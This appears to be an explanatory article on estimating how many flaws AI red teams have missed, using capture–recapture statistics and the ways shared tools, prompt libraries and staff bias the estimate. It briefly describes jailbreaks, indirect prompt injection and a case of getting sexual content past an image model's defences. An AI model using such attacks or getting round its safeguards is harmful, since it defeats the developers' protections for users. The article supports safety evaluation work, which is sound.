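# Shared tools, techniques and staff among AI red teams, and why overlap between their findings misleads

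## What AI red teams do and how overlap between them is used to count missing flaws

An AI red team is a group that tries to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the flaws before someone else exploits them. Most of this work now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models that can act for a user by running code or reading email. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, defined red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) quote that definition in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, which describes how OpenAI works with outside testers.

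Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had red teams probing the security of classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues add that the field still has no agreed scope, structure or standard of assessment, so the results of two exercises may be hard to compare.

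Developers have their own red teams and also bring in outsiders. Ahmad and colleagues list specialists in attacking software or in fields such as law and medicine, academic groups, firms that sell red teaming, and members of the public who compete for prizes. Government institutes also take part. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, published a guide to red-teaming methods in 2024. Volunteers also attack public chatbots without being asked. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that these researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report their findings to AI companies, so some of those findings may never enter any list that could be compared with another.

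In an organised campaign, the developer picks the testers, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them instructions and a report format, and afterwards turns the results into repeatable tests. Some testers write every prompt by hand, others use a second AI model to produce attacks in bulk, and many teams do both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safety frameworks of leading developers commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and red teaming often informs that analysis. A count of the flaws that nobody has found yet would be very useful for it.

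### Flaws and findings

A flaw is a distinct way a model fails under attack. A finding is one report of a flaw by one team or person. Two kinds of flaw are very common. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. An indirect prompt injection diverts an agent from its user's task through an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

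Many findings can reveal the same flaw. Red teamers testing DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got sexual content past its defences using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms. If ten testers had each submitted a different synonym, OpenAI would have had ten findings but, on a reasonable reading, one flaw. Whether a report counts as a finding also depends on a rule. In the programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the organisers scored each submission against a threshold, told participants which of their answers had passed, and allowed one resubmission per report.

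The harder problem is deciding when two findings show the same flaw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers three rules. A developer can sort failures into categories fixed in advance, treat two failures as the same if one repair covers both, or have a program judge how similar the two outputs are. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares jailbreaks by the parts they are built from. It sets aside the parts that all candidates share, then divides the number of remaining parts that two jailbreaks have in common by the number that appear in either. If two jailbreaks have three such parts each and share two of them, they score 2/4, or 0.5. If they also carry equal weight, the pair counts as about 1.3 jailbreaks instead of two.

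None of these rules is the single correct one, and the choice between them changes the measured overlap. Broader categories merge more findings, which makes two teams look more alike.

### The pond

Biologists have long used a method called capture–recapture to count animals that they cannot see all at once. The security researcher Dan Geer explained it to software people in *The Undiscovered* (2015), using a pond of frogs as an example. A biologist catches 41 frogs, bands them and puts them back. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, six of them banded.

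Six out of 62 is a little under 10%. If the banded frogs have mixed freely with the others, then bands should be about as common in the whole pond as in the second catch, so the 41 banded frogs make up a little under 10% of the population. That puts the population at about 424. In general form, with A for the size of the first catch, B for the second, m for the number of animals in both, and N for the population, the reasoning is that m/B should equal A/N, and therefore

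N = A × B / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It is unreliable when m is small. For example, a seventh banded frog would have lowered it to 363. Geer recommends a corrected version, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377 for the same catches.

Now let the pond be a language model and the frogs its flaws. Red team A finds 60 flaws, red team B finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 flaws. Together the teams have found 80 (60 plus 50, less the 30 that would otherwise count twice), so an estimated 20 remain undiscovered.

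| | Team B found it | Team B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A found it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Team A missed it | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Team B's list can also serve as a test of team A. A found 30 of the 50 flaws on it, or 60%. If A finds 60% of flaws in general, the 60 it found imply a total of 100. The correction for small numbers lowers this estimate only slightly, to 99.

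The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. Had the same two teams shared 40 flaws instead of 30, the estimated total would have fallen to 75, and they would already have found all but five. This arithmetic supports the natural feeling that the search must be nearly over when two teams keep reporting the same problems.

### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, state three formal conditions for the two-sample estimate: the population does not change between samples, its members are equally easy to catch within each sample, and presence in one sample is independent of presence in the other. A fourth condition, usually left unstated because it is obvious with banded frogs, is that the counter recognises a recaptured animal. All four conditions cause problems when the estimate is applied to AI models.

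For overlap to give a valid count, both teams must search the same fixed set of flaws. Developers make this hard, often for good reasons. Ahmad and colleagues describe campaigns in which testers see an early snapshot with no safeguards, a version with some of them, or the finished product. A team testing the early snapshot and a team testing the product are searching different sets of flaws. Repairs between the two searches have a similar effect, because team B cannot find a flaw that the developer fixed after team A reported it.

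The estimate also depends on matching the findings correctly. If reviewers fail to recognise five of the 30 common flaws because the teams described them differently, the overlap drops to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. Treating distinct flaws as the same makes the estimate too low.

Some flaws are also harder to find than others. A tester may find some on the first attempt, while others take days of work or knowledge of an obscure language. Two teams with nothing in common would both find the easy flaws and miss many of the hard ones, so their findings would overlap heavily even if many flaws remained.

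Estimating missing flaws from overlap assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that one team finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Chatterjee and Bhuyan illustrate how this assumption can fail with health officials who estimate how many people have hepatitis A by comparing a list of positive blood tests with a list of hospital patients. People who test positive are likely to go to hospital, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Being on one list can also make being on the other less likely, and Chatterjee and Bhuyan cite hospital and police records of children's injuries as an example.

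Two lists alone cannot show whether the condition holds. Measuring the dependence between team A and team B requires all four inner cells of the table above, but the fourth, the number of flaws both teams missed, is what the estimate is supposed to supply. From 60, 50 and 30 alone, a reader cannot tell whether the teams worked independently and found 80 of 100 flaws, or followed the same guide and found 80 of a much larger number. The stronger the dependence, the larger that number would be.

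### From design reviews to security

The method came into software through design reviews. Geer credits a 1993 paper by Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, whose work grew out of reviews at Bell Labs. They treated each reviewer's list of faults as a catch and estimated how many faults no reviewer had seen. Reviewers differ in skill and faults in difficulty, which introduces error into the estimate. No company would review one document enough times to measure that error, so Vander Wiel and Votta used simulations. They recommended, among other things, sorting faults into groups of roughly equal difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, provided that the groups are large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of the faults in each. They also suggested grouping reviewers by skill but did not pursue the idea.

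In his April 2015 column in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, Geer took up a question that the security writer Bruce Schneier had asked the year before, whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability is real progress if a program has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand. To find out, Geer proposed having three or more independent teams carry out penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, against the same target. He knew of nobody who had used the technique on undiscovered security holes.

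He also described a variant in which hunters remove the frogs they catch. If two hunts of equal effort catch 78 frogs and then 57, the estimated starting number is 78² / (78 − 57), or about 290. This variant suits a developer who repairs flaws between rounds of testing better than the banding method does, but it assumes that each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present. New readers have come to the column since AI systems became good at finding bugs. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, retell it for HackerOne, a company that runs bug-finding programmes, and use the variant to argue that vulnerabilities are dense. Their catch numbers are hypothetical, and they leave out Geer's list of assumptions.

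No published study appears to have applied capture–recapture to the findings of several AI red teams. Related work uses a single stream of tests. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species and uses the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance of finding something new from the share of observations that are of things seen only once so far. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same statistics to machine-learning systems to estimate how often a deployed system will meet conditions that its data barely cover.

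Li and colleagues come closest. In their method, a developer runs an AI system on one task after another, notes each new kind of failure, and updates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce another. The statistical guarantee holds even if the developer checks the limit after every test and stops once it is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing baseline. But the limit applies to the next task drawn from expected use, not to the number of flaws. A flaw that only a patient attacker would reach adds almost nothing to it, and finding such flaws is a large part of a red team's job.

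Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no harmful outputs can establish. If a harm occurs in 1% of attempts, 299 prompts without a failure are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. Clean results are much weaker evidence about rarer harms. For example, 520 prompts without a failure multiply the odds that the harm occurs once in 1,000 attempts, rather than once in 2,000, by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur's calculations assume roughly independent trials, so near-duplicate prompts would weaken them, much as teams copying one another weakens the evidence from overlap.

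### What AI red teams may have in common

A shared source is anything that directs several teams to the same flaws. Five kinds affect AI red teams: tools, prompt libraries, forums, instructions and staff.

Tools matter most where attacks are automated. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes the usual design, in which one model writes jailbreak attempts, another program scores the replies, and the cycle repeats. It reports that attackers that invent strategies by trial and error tend to end up with a narrow range of successful ones. Two teams that run the same program against the same model may therefore find the same strategies, just as several people have reported the same bugs to Linux kernel developers.

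A prompt library is a stored collection of attack prompts or templates that testers reuse. WildTeaming, a well-known automated method, randomly combines harmful requests and jailbreak tactics from large open pools, and a newer framework from the bank Capital One still uses such crowdsourced material. Some researchers try to discount what is already public. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores each vulnerability by its distance from the search's starting prompts and from public benchmarks. Prompt libraries also draw on forums where people post and adapt jailbreaks, and testers can take jailbreaks from those forums directly.

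Instructions can make teams' findings overlap even when the teams share no attacks. OpenAI's instructions may name the risk areas to prioritise, describe the existing safeguards and, in structured tests, specify the kinds of attacker to imagine. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that an internal team can begin a campaign by giving external testers its early observations and guidance on useful areas. This is sensible, but it means the first team's findings influence where the second team looks. Instructions can also reduce overlap. If a developer sends one team to test biology and another to test cybersecurity, the teams will have few findings in common, and applying the formula anyway will give an estimate that is far too high.

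Red teams also share staff. The same person can work for a developer, take a contract with a red-teaming firm and enter a public competition, and will probably try many of the same attacks each time.

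## The statistics of overlap when teams search the same places

Shared tools, prompts and staff raise the overlap between two teams, and simple algebra gives the size of the error this causes. The odds ratio connects the four groups of flaws in the earlier table (both teams found them, only A did, only B did, or neither did):

odds ratio = (both × neither) / (only A × only B)

The odds ratio compares how well team B did on two sets of flaws. Among the flaws A found, the odds that B also found one are both / only A. Among the flaws A missed, they are only B / neither. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the formula above. If A's success is unrelated to B's, the two odds are equal and the ratio is 1.

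Rearranging the formula gives the number that a developer wants:

neither = odds ratio × (only A × only B / both)

In terms of the four groups, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate comes to

estimated total = both + only A + only B + (only A × only B / both)

The first three terms count flaws the teams have already found, so the last term estimates how many remain. It is the formula for "neither" without the odds ratio, so it is too small by exactly that factor.

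In the earlier example, 30 flaws were on both lists, 30 only on A's and 20 only on B's, so the estimated number of flaws that neither team found is 30 × 20 / 30 = 20. If the odds ratio is 4, the true number is 80. In that case, A missed 100 flaws and B found 20 of them, so the odds that B found a flaw A missed were 1 to 4. B found 30 of the 60 flaws that A found, so the odds there were 1 to 1, or four times as high.

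| Odds ratio | Flaws remaining | Flaws in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 160 |
| 10 | 200 | 280 |

Every row of this table fits the same two lists. The total varies proportionally less than the number of flaws not yet found, because it includes the 80 already found at every odds ratio. At an odds ratio of 4, the estimated total of 100 is about 38% too low, but the estimate of flaws not yet found is 75% too low.

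The result is an identity, so it holds whatever causes the dependence. When the counts are small, even two unrelated teams will rarely produce a ratio of exactly 1. If two teams run the same program with the same settings and find the same 60 flaws, the estimate is 60 × 60 / 60 = 60 flaws in total, which implies that none are left to find, even if the model has 6,000.

### A library that covers 50 flaws

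A second form of the result shows where the dependence comes from. Each of the model's N flaws has some chance of being found by team A and some chance of being found by team B. If neither team influences the other, the chance that both find a particular flaw is the product of these two chances. Team A's expected number of finds is N times its average chance per flaw, and the same goes for team B. The expected overlap is N times the average of the products.

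An average of products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is positive if B's chances tend to be high on the same flaws as A's, negative if they tend to be low there, and zero if the two are unrelated. Let c be the covariance divided by the product of the two average chances. Then

expected overlap = N × (A's average chance) × (B's average chance) × (1 + c)

The Lincoln–Petersen formula divides the product of the two catches by this overlap. The average chances cancel, and as the number of flaws grows the estimate tends to

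N / (1 + c)

The estimate is right when c is 0 and half the true number when c is 1. Cutting the teams' hours does not change this, because if both worked less and every chance fell by half, c would stay the same.

Consider a model with 200 flaws and two teams that run the same prompt library, which covers 50 of them. Each team finds a covered flaw with probability 0.82, since it mostly has to run the right prompt and notice the result. It finds any other flaw with probability 0.10. The teams never speak to each other. The expected numbers are:

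| | 50 flaws in the library | 150 other flaws | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team finds | 41 | 15 | 56 |
| Both teams find | 33.6 | 1.5 | 35.1 |
| At least one team finds | 48.4 | 28.5 | 76.9 |
| Neither team finds | 1.6 | 121.5 | 123.1 |

The overlap among the 50 covered flaws is 50 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 33.6, and among the other 150 it is 150 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 1.5. Each team therefore shares 35.1 of its 56 findings with the other, a duplicate rate of about 63%. If the teams had each found 56 flaws independently, the rate would have been 56 out of 200, or 28%.

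The estimated total is 56 × 56 / 35.1, or about 89. The teams have found about 77 between them, so the estimate implies that about 12 remain, but the actual number is 123. Both forms of the result account for the gap. In the first, the odds ratio is about 9.9, and multiplying it by the estimated remainder (12.4 before rounding) gives 123. In the second, the covariance is 0.0972 and the product of the average chances is 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.0784, so c is 1.24 and the estimated total is 200 / 2.24, again about 89.

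Almost all of the flaws the teams missed lie outside the library. The teams found 48 of the 50 flaws inside it, and their agreement there is good evidence that few remain. The formula applies the high duplicate rate from the library to the other 150 flaws, of which the teams found fewer than a fifth.

Working harder with the same library makes the estimate worse. If both teams raised their success rate on covered flaws to 0.95 and did no better on the rest, their duplicate rate would rise to about 75% and the estimated number of remaining flaws would fall to five. The true number would still be about 122. If each team found every flaw the library covers and no others, the estimate would be none remaining out of a total of 50, which is just the number of flaws the library covers.

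### What programmers find difficult

Engineers encountered the same mathematics in the 1980s while trying to make software safe enough for aircraft and nuclear plants. Some had separate teams write programs to the same specification and ran all the programs at once, so that if one failed, another could still give the correct result. If each program failed once in a thousand uses, and the failures were independent, any two would fail together only once in a million uses.

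Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why this is too optimistic. They considered all the programmers who might write the software and, for each possible input, the proportion whose programs would get it wrong. In their model, "independently developed" means that the project picks its programmers at random from this population and the choice of one doesn't affect the choice of another. Even so, the probability that two programs fail together on a random input is the square of the average proportion plus the variance of that proportion across inputs, so the programs fail independently only if the proportion is the same for every input.

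If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of flight control software, for which landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than level flight in calm air.

The effect can be very large. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this work by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), includes a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability of about 0.00003, but in the model the probability is 0.0037, around 110 times as high. If one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

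The same reasoning applies to red teams, with flaws in place of inputs and a team finding a flaw in place of a program failing. If two teams use the same methods, so that both have the same chance of finding each flaw, the covariance is the variance of those chances across flaws, which cannot be negative. Such teams will on average overlap more than statistically independent ones unless every flaw is equally easy to find. Keeping the teams apart doesn't change this, so it doesn't make their lists statistically independent, as the estimate requires.

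Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the model to fault-finding, with two procedures run on one program. They showed that running the same procedure twice leaves at least as many faults as independence would predict. With two different procedures, more faults survive than independence predicts if the covariance is positive, meaning both tend to miss the same faults, and fewer survive if it is negative, meaning each tends to find the faults the other misses.

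This possibility comes from Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and if what is hard for one tends to be easy for the other, the programs can fail together less often than independent ones would. It is doubtful that this happens outside theory. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that the two patterns were positively correlated in data from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and negatively correlated in another experiment that they consider rather contrived. They saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

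The evidence for fault-finding is a little more encouraging. The 2000 paper uses an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults, taken from ones the researchers had seen at real contractors. The analysis covers 27 checkers, who learned to find faults by reading the code, and 36 testers, who learned to find them by running it. The two groups differed sharply on some faults. In the second program, 94% of testers and 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of checkers missed another.

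Part of the difference came from the type of fault. Four of the 16 faults involved a rule for converting track sections into computer-readable labels. Checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. Checkers missed the other 12 faults 33% of the time and testers 55%.

Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a checker and a tester together would miss 17.9% of the faults in the second program, compared with 21.7% if they had been independent. Two checkers would miss 25.3%, and two testers would miss 32.9%. In the first program, the covariance between checking and testing was very slightly positive.

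Putting the same figures into N / (1 + c) gives an overlap estimate for a large program with the same mix of faults. When both searchers use the same method, the estimate is between 75% and 84% of the true total. With one checker and one tester, it is about right for the first program and about 15% too high for the second. These values are rough, because the study used students and only eight planted faults per program, and the researchers calculated how pairs would do from individual results. But they show that the direction of the error can change with the choice of searchers. For the same pair of methods, the covariance was also positive in one program and negative in the other, so a value measured on one AI model may not hold for the next.

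### Copying a finding and sharing a hunting ground

The teams described so far have no effect on each other, but real red teams do, because their findings circulate. If team A publishes a jailbreak and team B tries it, A's success directly raises B's chance of finding that flaw. This differs from two teams running the same library, where each would have found the flaw without the other.

*On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2019) distinguishes two sources of dependence between lists of people. "List dependence" means that being on one list changes a person's chance of being on another. "Heterogeneity" means that some people are easier to catch than others, which makes two lists dependent even when neither influences the other. Either one biases the estimate of population size, and the two are usually confounded, so analysts cannot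 separate their effects in the data.

The numbers in the library example would all be the same if there were no library and the 50 covered flaws were easy ones that any competent tester finds 82% of the time. Direct copying can produce them too. In their 2017 paper, Chatterjee and Bhuyan propose a model in which, for some share of the population, the second list repeats the first, including its omissions, and for the rest the two lists are independent. Suppose that all 200 flaws are equally hard, that each team has a 28% chance of finding each one, and that team B's result repeats team A's for 48% of them. Each team again finds 56 flaws, they share 35, and both miss 123.

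So even a developer who knew that 123 flaws remained could not tell from the table whether the teams had copied each other, used the same prompts or found the same easy flaws. These causes need different remedies. A developer can prevent copying by having the teams work at the same time and keep their findings secret until the end. Secrecy doesn't help if the teams share a prompt library, in which case one of them would have to use other material. If some flaws are easier to find than others, neither measure will help much, though a team with a different approach might find different flaws easy.

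Records from outside the table can sometimes show why two teams' findings overlap. If team B's logs show that it pasted in A's published prompt an hour after publication, B copied. Matching tool lists would point to a shared source instead.

Nobody has the full table, and *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (Chatterjee and Mukherjee, 2018) shows formally why two lists cannot make up for this. The general model for two lists has four unknowns, but the data supply only three counts. The unknowns are the size of the population, the chance of being on the first list, and the chance of being on the second list, which can differ between things that are on the first list and things that are not.

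In the example with 60, 50 and 30, B found half of the flaws on A's list. B also found 20 flaws that were not on A's list, but its success rate on the flaws A missed is unknown because nobody knows how many there are. Chatterjee and Mukherjee call a population "recapture prone" when the second list is more likely to include items on the first list than items missing from it, and "recapture averse" when it is less likely to. The counts are equally consistent with both.

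Chatterjee and Mukherjee tried giving equal weight to all values of the three unknown chances and averaging over them, but this does not solve the problem. Whatever the counts, the resulting measure of how well each population size fits the data falls steadily as the population grows. It therefore always favours the smallest possible population, which is the number of distinct items already on the two lists. The overlap affects the answer only by determining that number. Methods for correcting or bounding the estimate all rely on information that the two lists do not contain, such as the direction of the dependence or a third list.

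Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2019) note that if neither list influences the other, differences in how easy things are to catch do not bias the estimate as long as they affect only one list. Suppose team A uses the library as before, while team B finds each of the 200 flaws with a probability of 28%, whether or not the library covers it. On average they share 56 × 0.28, or 15.7, flaws, which gives an estimate of 200, the true number. Team B's chances need not be equal, provided they are unrelated to A's. But it is hard to imagine two teams whose chances are unrelated, since an obvious flaw is likely to be obvious to both.

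### When teams divide the ground

The error reverses when the teams overlap too little. In the library example, if team B instead uses a different library that covers another 50 flaws and works equally well, each team still finds 56 flaws. The overlap drops to about 9.2, because each team finds flaws in the other's library only 10% of the time. The estimated total is 56 × 56 / 9.2, or about 341, which implies 238 unfound flaws when there are 97. The odds ratio is about 0.41 and c is −0.41.

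With this arrangement, the two teams find 103 flaws between them, compared with 77 for the same effort when they shared a library. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues prove a general version of this for software faults. If two procedures are equally good when each is run twice, running each once will leave fewer faults than running either one twice. A developer who combines different procedures should also expect a higher overlap estimate, because the teams will have fewer findings in common.

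A developer can produce the same effect by assigning teams to different subjects, telling a team to avoid known flaws, or paying only for new ones. If team A finds 60 flaws and the developer gives team B the list and asks it to look for others, B may return 50 findings with no overlap. The basic formula then divides by zero. The corrected version that Geer recommends for small overlaps gives 61 × 51 − 1, or 3,110 flaws, but only because B was told to avoid A's findings.

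Negative dependence occurs in ordinary official data. Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater (2021), in *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data*, estimated how many Polish employers had job vacancies by matching public employment office records against a commercial job board that charges for advertisements. Few employers appeared in both, plausibly because one that has paid for an advertisement has less reason to go to a public office. The researchers treated the sources as negatively dependent and derived a new estimator, because the standard formula would have overestimated the number of employers.

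Both kinds of dependence can occur in one campaign. Two teams might share a library, which raises the overlap, but have orders to use it on different subjects, which lowers it. The errors could cancel, but no one could tell from the lists whether they had. The estimate can be treated as a minimum, as it often is, only if the dependence is positive on balance, and even then chance variation can push it too high. A developer who has deliberately given teams different work cannot assume that the dependence is positive on balance.

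### Flaws reported only once

Some methods use the number of flaws with only one report instead of the overlap between two lists. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the Good–Turing estimator to software that is nearly ready for release. They use the share of reports that describe a defect reported only once to estimate the chance that the next user will meet a defect no tester reported. They argue that this estimate tends to be too high, since some defects with one report are common ones that happened to be reported once. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%.

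The estimate depends on each report being a separate encounter with the model, and copying can push it to zero. Suppose red teamers file 100 reports, 20 of which describe flaws that nobody else reported. The estimate is 20%. If the testers then post their findings on a forum, and other people try those 20 attacks and report each one once more, there are 120 reports and no flaw has only one. The estimate falls to 0%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. If people had copied only ten of the 20, the estimate would have been 10 out of 110, or 9%. The estimate also no longer errs on the safe side, because copies make rare flaws look common.

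Merging duplicate reports has the opposite effect. If a developer does this before passing on the list, each flaw appears once and the estimate is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using such lists and recommend using records of how many users each defect affected instead.

Testers who share a library without copying each other's reports cause a subtler problem. A low share of once-only flaws may accurately predict that the next report from a similar tester is unlikely to contain a new flaw, because that tester would probably use the same library. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the related point that the same calculation measures a different risk for a program that generates test inputs than for the people who use the software. Similarly, a red team's reports measure the risk from people who attack as the red team does, and an attacker with other tools may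 easily find new flaws.

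## Estimates that allow for shared search

Statisticians have several ways to correct an overlap estimate when the lists depend on each other. Each supplements the two lists with a label on every flaw, another list, or a judgement about how strong the dependence could be. The 200-flaw example is useful for testing these corrections because the true number of flaws is known. In that example, two teams share a prompt library that covers 50 of a model's 200 flaws, and each team finds 82% of the covered flaws and 10% of the others. The ordinary estimate implies that 12 flaws remain unfound, but the true number is 123.

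### Splitting flaws by what the library covers

The simplest correction is to make separate estimates for the flaws the library tests for and those it doesn't. Each team finds 41 of the covered flaws and the teams share 33.6, so the estimate is 41 × 41 / 33.6, or 50. Each team finds 15 of the other flaws and they share 1.5, which gives 15 × 15 / 1.5, or 150. Both estimates are correct because every flaw within a group is equally easy to find and the teams do not influence each other.

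The estimate of 150 is much less reliable than the 50 because it rests on an expected overlap of 1.5 flaws, and a real overlap has to be a whole number. The table below assumes that each team finds 15 flaws outside the library. The chances are calculated from the 1% probability that both teams find any particular such flaw, and the last column uses the correction for small numbers that Geer recommends.

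| Flaws outside the library that both teams found | Chance | Estimated total | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none (division by zero) | 255 |
| 1 | 34% | 225 | 127 |
| 2 | 25% | 113 | 84 |
| 3 | 13% | 75 | 63 |
| 4 or more | 6% | 56 or fewer | 50 or fewer |

One match more or fewer can halve or double the estimate. By the usual formula, the standard error of the estimate of 150 (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) is about 110. To reduce the standard error to 30, each team would have to find about 29% of the flaws outside the library, nearly three times as many as it does now.

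Flaws have to be grouped by whether the shared library covers them. A flaw is covered if some prompt in the library would reveal it, regardless of who found it or how. If team A finds a covered flaw by running the library and team B finds the same flaw by hand, sorting findings by method puts the two reports in different groups and hides the match. Sorting by which team used the library also fails. If both teams used it, there is only one group. If only A used it, all of A's findings go in one group and all of B's in the other, so neither group contains any overlap. The groups also have to include flaws that nobody found, and those can't be sorted by how they were found.

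A developer could run the library several times on the version of the model that the teams tested and note which of the reported flaws it reveals. The developer should use the library as it stood during the campaign, because if its maintainers have since added the teams' findings, every reported flaw will look like one the library could already have found.

Splitting fails if some flaws within a group are still easier to find than others. Suppose 30 of the 150 flaws outside the library are easy ones that each team finds 42% of the time, and each team finds the other 120 only 2% of the time. Each team still finds 15 flaws outside the library, but the teams now have 5.3 of them in common, and the estimate for that group drops from 150 to 42. The estimated total is 92, hardly better than the 80 from an unsplit estimate.

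Census statisticians split populations by age, race, sex and region to reduce the same problem. Chatterjee and Bhuyan point out that splitting may not remove dependence that arises when being on one list affects the chance of being on another. If team B copies team A's published jailbreaks, it will find A's flaws in both groups more often than it otherwise would, and both estimates will be too low.

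### Adding a third team

Three teams give seven counts instead of three. Let n110 be the number of flaws that A and B found and C missed, n001 the number that only C found, and so on. If team C runs the same library and does as well as the others, the expected numbers are:

| Found by | Flaws |
|---|---|
| All three teams (n111) | 27.7 |
| Exactly two teams (n110, n101, n011) | 7.4 for each pair |
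| Exactly one team (n100, n010, n001) | 13.5 for each team |
| No team (n000) | 109.6 |

The usual tool for such a table is a log-linear model, which Stephen Fienberg applied to the problem in 1972. It writes the logarithm of each expected number as a sum of terms. There is a constant, a term for how much each team finds, a term for how strongly each pair of teams depends on each other, and a term for a three-way interaction. That makes eight terms, and there are only seven counts, so analysts set the three-way interaction to zero. The number of flaws that nobody found is then

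n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)

In the example, this gives 27.718 × 13.478³ / 7.402³, or about 167 remaining flaws, when the true number is about 110. The three-team estimate is about 50% too high, even though the model allows for dependence between every pair of teams. The two-team estimate was far too low.

The cause is the missing three-way term. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, explain the assumption in terms of odds ratios. A and B may depend on each other to any degree, but the odds ratio between them must be the same among the flaws that C found as among the flaws that C missed. Among the flaws C found, all four numbers are observable, and the ratio is

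(n111 × n001) / (n101 × n011) = 6.8

The ratio among the flaws C missed depends on n000, which is unknown. The formula sets n000 so that this ratio is also 6.8. The real ratio is 4.5, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 6.8 / 4.5.

There was little reason to expect the two ratios to match. The library covers 41 of the 56 flaws C found but only nine of the 144 C missed, so A and B agree to different degrees on the two groups.

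The size and even the direction of the error depend on how often the teams succeed. In each row below, all three teams run the library and have the same success rates.

| Success on the 50 covered flaws | Success on the other 150 | Estimated remaining | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10% | 167 | 110 |
| 95% | 10% | 1,694 | 109 |
| 50% | 2% | 19 | 147 |

When teams with a shared library worked harder, the two-team estimate fell towards zero. With three teams, the same extra work makes the estimate grow very large, because its denominator contains the counts of flaws missed by exactly one team, and very few of the flaws the library covers are missed by exactly one team.

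Analysts cannot detect any of this from the counts, because the model has as many terms as there are counts and so fits them perfectly whether or not the assumption is true. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) argues that the whole field has this problem. Any method needs an untestable assumption to estimate how many members are on no list, and two models that fit the lists identically can give arbitrarily different totals. The paper says that there is no default assumption, and that analysts who cannot justify one from what they know about the data should not publish an estimate.

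### What a third team does show

A third team's findings can reveal dependence, even if they can't measure how strong it is. In the example, the findings of any two teams yield an estimated total of 89 flaws, but the three teams together found 90 different flaws, so the two-team estimate must be too low.

The same thing happened with real data in Brussels. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, estimated how many people in the city inject drugs. They had three samples: a field study whose participants recruited people they knew, the records of two drug treatment centres, and the records of a crisis centre with a night shelter. Together the samples contained 306 people, but the field study and the crisis centre alone gave an estimate of 272.

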